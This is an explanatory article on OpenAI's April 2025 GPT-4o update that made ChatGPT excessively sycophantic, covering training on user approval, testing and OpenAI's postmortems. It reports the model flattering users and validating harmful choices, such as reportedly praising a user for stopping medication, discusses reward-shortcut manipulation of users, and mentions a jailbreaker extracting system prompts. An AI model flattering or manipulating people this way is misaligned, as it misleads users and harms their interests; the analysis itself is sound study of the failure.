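# The April 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Update: User Approval as a Training Target

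## How ChatGPT is trained and tested, and why approval is a proxy

The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update was a short-lived revision of GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained straight away that the chatbot now praised nearly anything they typed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down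 clicks had probably contributed to the problem, and that OpenAI had given good results with test users more weight than the doubts of some of its own expert testers.

In some accounts of how AI could go badly wrong, people gradually lose control over their future because AI systems get ever better at producing what people can measure, which was never quite what they wanted. Whether the April update was a small, real case of that failure or an ordinary botched release that resembles it depends a good deal on what OpenAI was measuring and at which stage of making the model the measurement had its effect.

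### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. A base model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully. OpenAI trains it to do so in a second phase, called post-training, which the company outlined in its longer account. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses, written by humans or existing models, and learns to produce similar ones.

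Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, and one or more reward signals give each response a score. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This repeats over a great many prompts.

Fine-tuning requires good answers that someone has already produced. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts and strengthens whatever earns a high score, including habits that no one at the company had in mind. If opening with a compliment raises the average score even slightly, training will favour compliments.

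In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's judgements, usually indirectly. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Clicks from ChatGPT users are also human feedback, but paid raters follow instructions about what counts as a good answer, while users are busy with their own tasks and usually don't click at all.

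OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. It says they reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It also says the relative weighting of the signals shapes the model's final behaviour. Adding a new signal reduces the relative influence of the old ones, even if their own weights stay the same. OpenAI has not disclosed the weights or what its "primary reward signal" consists of, saying only that this signal had been holding sycophancy in check.

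OpenAI repeats this process during a model's life. Between GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the rollback, it released five major updates, each with new post-training. Its staff typically test many small adjustments separately, merge them into one model, and evaluate the result. The April candidate merged changes to how feedback was used, to memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations), and to how recent the training data was, among others.

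### How a candidate reaches the public

OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before release. Offline evaluations run it on fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations can block a launch; at the time, they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Expert staff also spend hours talking to the model to catch what the automated tests miss, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small share of users and comparing their clicks, preferences between side-by-side responses and patterns of use with other users'.

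According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. They used scores on intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow these to a handful, and one version was the clear favourite in the A/B test. One measure that counted was the rate at which users returned daily or weekly, which had become important inside the company by that April.

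So user approval can act on ChatGPT in two quite different places. As a reward, it changes the model's weights, over and over, and can build up a habit that none of the engineers intended. As a test result it changes nothing inside any candidate; it only helps decide which of them everyone gets. Selection of this second sort is the blunter instrument. Given five candidates, an A/B test can pick the most flattering of the five, but it can't produce a sixth that flatters more. (If later candidates build on the winner, of course, the choices may add up.)

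In April, user approval influenced both training and testing, which weakened the A/B test as an independent check on training. If training has already pushed a model towards responses that earn thumbs-up clicks, a good score on clicks mostly confirms that the training worked, and is weak evidence about whether users are better off. Of the checks listed, the vibe check was best placed to catch a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

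It is unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward before April 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that April seemed to be the first time, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described teaching its models with this feedback as if it were standard practice. The company may therefore have added a new reward or given more weight to an existing one.

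### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Suppose a call centre manager wants customers' problems solved. She can't easily observe that, so she counts the calls each agent finishes in an hour. At first the count helps her spot agents who dawdle. Then she ties bonuses to it, and the agents discover that the fastest way to finish a difficult call is to transfer it or let the line drop. Calls per hour keep rising while fewer problems get solved. Proxy failure, often called Goodhart's law, happens when a proxy is pursued so hard that it keeps rising while the goal stalls or declines.

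The manager's proxy was reasonable. Among agents who paid no attention to the count, those who finished more calls probably did solve more problems. The proxy failed because agents could also finish more calls without solving more problems, and the pressure to raise the count was strong enough that somebody did.

OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Thumbs-up clicks are a proxy for much the same thing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, gives the company's clearest written statement of the underlying goal. It says that by default the assistant should assume that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. A click doesn't measure any of those directly. Users usually click soon after reading an answer, so the click reflects only what they can see at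 that point. Clicks are still informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a person who has just received warm encouragement for a business plan with a fatal flaw has no reason to click thumbs-down until the flaw appears, perhaps a year later, and by then any thumbs-up they gave will long since have influenced training.

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline during the week of the update. It called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She wrote that this felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If she had rated the response before those doubts began, she would presumably have given it a thumbs-up.

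The return rate has the same weakness. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Usefulness must often be the reason, but people also come back to things that merely please them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

The gap may be fairly narrow in ordinary use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, graded the agreeableness of chatbot responses in three public collections of human preferences. People favoured the more agreeable response only modestly on average, and ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in all three. However, none of the collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and training on ratings for long enough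 can still turn a modest preference for agreeable responses into a strong habit in the model.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user beyond what truth or the user's interest supports. Agreeing with a correct claim is therefore not sycophantic, nor is sympathising with someone who has had a bad day. When measuring sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a failure only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

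Researchers have used the term "sycophancy" inconsistently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call it a "fragmented construct" in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*. This matters here because the experiments and user studies relevant to the April episode don't all measure the same kind of sycophancy.

Agreement with a false claim is the easiest form of sycophancy to test, because there is a right answer to compare with. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says he believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model is sycophantic if it answers 6 when asked neutrally but 5 when asked by this user. The neutral question shows whether the model knows the right answer.

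Unearned praise needs its own measure, since a model can call the user brilliant and still correct his arithmetic. It is also harder to score, because praise that suits a child may be absurd for an engineer. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) therefore define excessive praise as max(0, *P* − *W*), where *P* is the praise in the response and *W* is the praise warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, but in 53.9% of its responses on moral reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, the rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. A sycophancy test made up of factual questions would miss most of the excessive praise.

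Sycophancy has the most serious consequences when a chatbot validates a harmful feeling or plan, often with no fact in dispute. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who fails an exam and concludes that his whole future is ruined, and a chatbot that replies that he is probably right. The cases reported in April were worse. Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reports that one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication with the words "I am so proud of you". OpenAI declined to comment on the case, and the evidence for it is the user's own account.

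When a question has no right answer, researchers need another standard. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models' responses with people's. Some of their material came from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly and other users judge them. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Forum users said he should have taken them home, while GPT-4o called his intention to clean up "commendable". In cases where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 42% of the time on average. On more general requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for human respondents. I think this second comparison is weaker, since strangers on the internet may just be unsympathetic.

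These forms of sycophancy can change independently. Vennemeyer and colleagues took a model's average internal activity on examples that showed a given behaviour and subtracted the average on examples that didn't, which gave them a direction inside the network for that behaviour. Adding the praise direction while the model was running increased praise and left agreement nearly unchanged, and the direction for sycophantic agreement was just as selective. They repeated the result on models from two families. They used simple arithmetic and facts, with some checks on harder conversations, and a single reward could still affect several behaviours at once even if their directions are separate. But the finding means that a model that has stopped agreeing with false sums may flatter as much as before.

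### The rule OpenAI already had

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy before the update. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision of the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the revision addressed overly agreeable answers. The version in force at the release was dated 11 April, two weeks earlier, and has a section titled "Don't be sycophantic".

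In that document, OpenAI wrote that the facts in an answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question. When asked to critique someone's work, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, OpenAI counts a reply as a violation because it admires the imagery of a haiku about a McDonald's meal in a hotel room but never mentions that the poem lacks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI also rules out white lies, such as assuring a man who has cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. It asks the assistant to point out, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to run against the user's long-term goals.

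The April update failed by that standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had a partial defense, because it states in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. But that caveat suits a model that is gradually coming to follow the document better than it suits an update that, in OpenAI's words, made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

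A written rule does not directly control a model's behavior. Training adjusts the model to earn higher scores, so the rule against sycophancy could shape GPT-4o only to the extent that a reward signal reflected it. The rule could prevent a release only if a test or a tester found a violation and the company acted on it. In April 2025, OpenAI's deployment tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

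## OpenAI's two postmortems

OpenAI found out how much the new model flattered people only after releasing it to all users. The company published two posts explaining what happened, on 29 April and 2 May 2025, and most of what outsiders know about how it trained and approved the update comes from them.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that Friday that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". That day's entry in OpenAI's *Model release notes*, a public log, described better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not mention user feedback. According to Neowin's launch-day news report, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*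 (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores because improvements in things like "vibes" are hard to quantify. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, called the update the fastest the company had ever shipped for the main GPT-4o line and described the model as "super engaging".

Staff spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), first published on Saturday 26 April, reports that Altman conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering heavily) and promised a fix. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that he wrote on Sunday 27 April that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that some parts of it were very good.

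OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as the company had expected. Late that night, staff changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would "hopefully" get it later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI published its short explanation the same day and the longer one on Friday 2 May.

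### The change to the system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions that the company places before every conversation. The model processes them along with the user's messages, so editing them can change the model's behaviour within minutes without changing its weights.

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets chatbots to bypass their makers' restrictions) had extracted this one before and after the edit. Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the new one, OpenAI told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

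For a day or so, this looked like the whole explanation. McLaughlin posted that OpenAI had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote", and Willison at first described the old wording as the prompt that caused the sycophancy. He then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it was in the prompt long before the flattery began. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former US government technologists, still repeated McLaughlin's remark without the correction.

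If one careless instruction had caused the flattery, training on user approval would have had little to do with it, and deleting the instruction would have fixed the problem completely. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cited, argued that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and prompting can't simply turn it off. OpenAI's response is consistent with this. It credited the new prompt with mitigating "much of the negative impact" but still replaced the weights.

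### Two explanations

On 29 April OpenAI explained the problem in about two sentences. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so GPT-4o had drifted towards responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only when describing how it usually teaches models to apply its written principles. It did not mention a new reward, the memory changes, the pre-launch tests or its testers' doubts. The Decoder summarised the post as an admission that OpenAI had given too much influence to thumbs-up signals, which was a reasonable inference, but OpenAI had not written that. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

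OpenAI also treated the problem, in part, as a matter of differing preferences. With so many users, it wrote, "a single default can't capture every preference", and it promised to let people choose between several default personalities and steer ChatGPT with feedback in real time. These options would help users who dislike flattery but do much less for those who enjoy it, who are the most likely to be harmed by it. For example, someone whose chatbot has just praised him for giving up his medication probably won't look in the settings for a stricter personality.

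In its far more specific post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several candidate improvements, including changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had "looked beneficial individually", but each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that this had likely amplified the shift.

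OpenAI was more tentative about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not say how fresher data could make a model flatter people.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless individually could together make a model flatter users. Suppose that under the existing rewards, a flattering reply scores 2 points less than a plain one. A new thumbs reward then adds 1.5 points to the flattering reply's score, and another change adds 1 point. With only one of these changes, the plain reply still scores higher, by 0.5 points with the thumbs reward or 1 point with the other change, so training keeps discouraging flattery. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.5 points higher, and training reinforces flattery instead. In this example, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the flattery came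 from the thumbs reward, since removing either change would have prevented it.

The phrase "looked beneficial individually" can be read less charitably. OpenAI judged each change with the tests it had, and none of them tracked sycophancy. The thumbs signal alone could have made the model markedly more flattering and still have looked beneficial, particularly if OpenAI considered whether users liked the result.

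Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how companies train language models, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such a model would have had to learn from single responses, each with one click attached, instead of from paired comparisons, which is unusual but feasible. Lambert thinks it "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against", and he holds that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. The inference is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed that such a reward model existed. His claim about the simplest reward also seems too strong, because a simple reward with a tiny weight need not dominate.

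Lambert observed that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but he had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. In its 2 May post, OpenAI defended the feedback signal by saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but it did not say what a thumbs-up usually means.

Staff also took questions about the episode on Reddit. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in how it incorporated user feedback, according to Georgetown Law. Her statement supports the view that feedback was an important cause, because she was in charge of the model's personality, but "nuance" is vague. It could mean that OpenAI gave the clicks too much weight overall, or that it needed to discount them in particular kinds of conversation, such as those about a user's health or beliefs.

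### What each check found

OpenAI wrote that the candidate's offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those that tested behaviour. It later concluded that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI gave no separate results for the safety evaluations, but the model presumably passed, because OpenAI runs these checks before any A/B test. The checks were aimed mostly at malicious users, so they had little bearing on how the model answered someone who wanted an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products. It did not say whether anyone had red-teamed this update.

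OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company explained that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

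A test might not have been enough, either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had one, but asked what it would have shown. A bad score also stops a launch only if the company acts on it, and in April OpenAI did not formally treat a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

The vibe check produced the only warning. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and according to its 2 May post, they noticed that something was wrong without identifying what it was.

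In the A/B test that followed, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox whom Nolan quoted, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 reformulation of Coca-Cola that won taste tests and then provoked a public backlash. Piper guessed that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users come to hate flattery once it is everywhere. That would explain why the model tested well and launched badly, if the test relied on brief comparisons. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the test ran, how many people took part, or which of its measures improved.

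The A/B test may also have measured approval correctly. The people who complained on social media were self-selected and may have been a minority, so perhaps most users did like the new model. If so, measuring approval better would not have helped, because OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as the thing it wanted. OpenAI came close to this view when it wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how the model was doing on sycophancy.

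The people deciding had to weigh good scores and satisfied test users against what OpenAI called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI says they launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and that this was "the wrong call".

Users' preferences had counted in OpenAI's release decisions for some time. When the company updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it described the new version in its release notes as one that "ChatGPT users tend to prefer" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed.

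Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. He estimates that a lab checks something like hundreds of signals before a release of this kind. Slightly odd models are common, the oddness is hard to pin down, and researchers build their careers on trusting measurements over gut feeling. How far this excuses OpenAI depends on how often its testers had felt that a candidate was off when nothing turned out to be wrong, which OpenAI has not published. Discounting the testers was understandable if they complained about every model, but reckless if they seldom did.

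OpenAI described a choice between launching and withholding the update, but staff could also have delayed it for a week and tried to work out what was bothering the testers. An hour of asking the model to assess bad ideas might well have been enough to find out. Neither post explains why the launch couldn't wait. McLaughlin's boast about the fastest update yet suggests that the company prized speed, and Georgetown Law cites a 10 April Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. No public evidence connects those cuts to this update, and OpenAI did not list haste among the causes.

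### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise in the 2 May post was to formally treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as "blocking concerns". It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, reviewers could have stopped the April update because of the testers' doubts alone.

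Reviewers could have blocked the model, but nothing would have required them to. OpenAI set no threshold for blocking a model, did not say who would decide, and did not give its expert testers a veto. A reviewer could have considered the testers' doubts, found them too vague, and still approved the model.

Most of the other promises were also about testing. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It would also broaden its offline evaluations, improve its A/B tests, measure more closely how well models follow the Model Spec, and give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions. For some releases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early and report back. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a click, but people who sign up to test ChatGPT early probably like it more than most users do.

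OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and publish the known limitations of each one. It said it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Altman had in fact announced it on X, but neither he nor the release notes gave users reason to expect the model to agree with them more.

Critics noticed that OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. On 29 April it said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and refining its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. The reforms it listed on 2 May covered evaluation, approval and communication, but not the reward signals. In the same post it described the thumbs signal as "often useful".

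OpenAI would have lost some useful information by giving up the clicks, but it had intermediate options. It could have trained only on thumbs-down clicks, used clicks for testing but not training, or paired them with a reward that penalises flattery. It did not publicly commit to any of these. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate click, because it is measured after some bad advice has come to light. But it is still a form of approval, and a person can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts him.

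If clicks remain a reward, training may keep pushing models towards agreeableness. OpenAI must then rely on its other rewards to counter that pressure and on its release tests to catch what those rewards fail to prevent. Judging whether the reforms were strong enough for that requires evidence from later releases.

### How much of the blame belongs to the thumbs signal

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and hedged nearly every causal statement with "may", "likely" or "we believe". *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, recommended the explanation to readers who don't know how companies adjust these models, but said that "many concrete details are lacking". At the end of July, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had still published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged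 for anyone to verify them independently. Georgetown's open questions included who had authorised the release and what score a model needed to pass.

The most serious omission on the question of cause is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers retrain a model with one change removed and see what difference it makes. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI named would take eight models, and more if the unnamed changes mattered too. That is expensive, but an easier check was probably available. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately, so it may well have had versions of GPT-4o with the thumbs signal but without the other changes. Testing those versions for sycophancy would have shown whether the signal alone could produce the flattery. OpenAI has not published such a result, the weights of its rewards, or any scores from the tests it ran before launch.

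Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT was a factor in the choice of model. Neither post mentions this rate. OpenAI referred only to "usage patterns" as one of the things it looks at in an A/B test, so its tentative account of the causes may also be incomplete.

On 27 April, Altman blamed the last *couple* of updates. If GPT-4o had already become too flattering in March, a reward that OpenAI first added in April can't be the whole cause. His remark would be consistent with a larger role for users' thumbs ratings if OpenAI had been training on them for longer, as its 29 April post seemed to imply. What OpenAI has published is equally consistent with the ratings having caused most of the problem and with their having worsened an existing tendency to flatter.

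## What employees told reporters, and how outsiders read the episode

In November 2025, nearly seven months after the rollback, the New York Times published an account of the update from inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Their accounts mostly agree with OpenAI's postmortems, but they give the return rate a much larger part in the choice of model and suggest that the testers' complaint was less vague than OpenAI had made it sound.

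### How HH won

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, oversaw the April update. He told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was "controversial at the time" because staff were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the view that usage mattered, which Turley shared, had prevailed at OpenAI.

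OpenAI's staff used the name HH for the version whose responses users preferred in the A/B test. Users were also more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran a vibe check and said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and OpenAI launched HH despite the team's concerns.

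The main detail this account adds is daily return. When OpenAI wrote on 2 May that "positive signals from the users" had decided the launch, most readers would have assumed that the test users had said they liked the model, which is a different proxy from coming back the next day. A user may have no reason to return tomorrow once ChatGPT has fully answered his tax question, but he has a reason to return every day if he enjoys hearing how insightful he is.

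The return rate may also fit one of the testers' complaints better than the thumbs signal does. A thumbs rating applies to a single response, so it doesn't directly reward a model for prolonging a conversation, which HH apparently did too much. This is weak evidence, since users may simply like answers that end with an offer to do more. As far as has been publicly reported, OpenAI used return rates only to choose between finished candidates, not as a reward in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that such selection could be enough to favour models that retain users, even if no one intends it.

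OpenAI is open about its interest in return rates. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Wanting people to come back is different from wanting to keep them in the chat for hours.

### What OpenAI's teams blamed

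On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in a makeshift war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley recalled thinking. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams reviewed what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

This diagnosis is blunter than the one OpenAI published that Friday, in which several changes each "may have played a part". The reporters do not explain how the teams reached their conclusion. Staff could hardly have retrained the model without the suspected cause in a day or two, so the conclusion may have been an informed judgement by people who knew how the model was trained, rather than the result of an experiment.

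Clicks may not have been the only form of user approval used in training. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites people involved in the training who said researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their queries and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. They also said that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In its 2 May post, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side comparisons only as something it looked at in A/B tests.

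In these comparisons, as with thumbs-up clicks, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks this probably leads to sycophancy. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant, which a paid rater reading the same plan would not have.

If OpenAI had been training on users' choices for about a year, it would be less surprising that the flattery began before April. The software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for their sycophancy "for months", and that the latest update had increased it. He had already been advising users to pretend that someone else had written their work.

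### The return to GG

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from late March. Altman, its chief executive, had just complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, in a post that Willison preserved on his blog. If he meant that literally, he was criticizing GG as well as HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had decided to go back to GG by the Sunday he posted the complaint. It chose GG because that version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, which it would have lost by restoring an older one.

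On 2 May OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses". This may well have been true, since GG could flatter people a good deal and still be more balanced than HH. But users who read that OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update would have had little reason to suspect that its replacement was also sycophantic, though less so. To Vima also reports that the March version "remained sycophantic".

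The company had also received warnings before HH existed as a product, so HH did not prompt them. In March, Altman and other leaders received several puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar".

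### How well supported the account is

The reporters' main claims vary in how openly they are sourced and in how far OpenAI's own statements support them.

| Claim | Who told the reporters | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| The return rate was an important yardstick by April 2025 | No source given, though Turley described the tracking on the record | It watches whether users return |
| Users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily | Four employees | Test users seemed to like the model; no figures |
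| Model Behavior thought HH felt off | One member of the team | Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off |
| The team set up a Slack channel about sycophancy | Three employees | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked | No source given | The thumbs signal probably contributed |
| OpenAI chose GG to keep its technical gains | No source given | Nothing |

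The two accounts come closest to contradicting each other over the Slack channel. If the team was discussing sycophancy by name before the launch, it had identified the fault, so it is misleading to call its warning a feeling that something was off. Both accounts could still be accurate. The discussion may have been informal, with nobody recording sycophancy as a test finding. The channel may also have opened later than the reporters imply, since they give no date for it.

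The reporters also place the vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists the A/B test last among its checks. If the reporters are right, the Model Behavior team objected to a model that had already won the test, so the team probably needed a stronger case to be heard.

Both the Model Behavior team member and the company that overruled the team have some reason to misremember the team's warning, the member as clearer than it was and the company as vaguer. OpenAI's internal messages would settle how clear the warning was. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 what those messages showed about the company's knowledge of the risk, but OpenAI has not published them.

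### A training error or a predictable result

Two days after OpenAI's longer postmortem, Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people he knew in AI thought the flattery was intentional, and that OpenAI had withdrawn it only because of the backlash. He thought they were mistaking "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error" for malice, and that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests. He conceded that AI companies were under growing pressure to retain users. But he had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several of these companies, and he said retention wasn't "remotely on their radar". He said they were busy with more immediate problems, such as making a model permissive enough, but not too permissive, on sensitive topics.

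The Times investigation supports Lambert's account of the people who trained the model. Model Behavior, the team that worked most closely on ChatGPT's personality, objected to HH. But the people who shape a model's behaviour don't necessarily choose which model to release. Turley and the product team had cared about return rates for two years, so Lambert may have underestimated how much retention influenced the launch.

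Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, thought the problem lay in the source of the reward. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* reported that, while HH was still in use, he wrote that AI companies give their models "a mandate to be a people pleaser at all costs" and that the danger extended well beyond OpenAI. After the second postmortem, he argued that reinforcement learning tends to find easy shortcuts to a high score, and that the source of the score determines what those shortcuts are. A model scored on solving mathematics problems might cheat its way to technically correct answers, which Shear thought did little harm, but for a model scored on users' reactions, the shortcut is to manipulate the users. He concluded that companies should never take the reward from users.

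Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more cautious version of this argument. He was glad OpenAI had published the details, but he thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Unlike Shear's rule, his objection does not exclude training on thumbs-down clicks.

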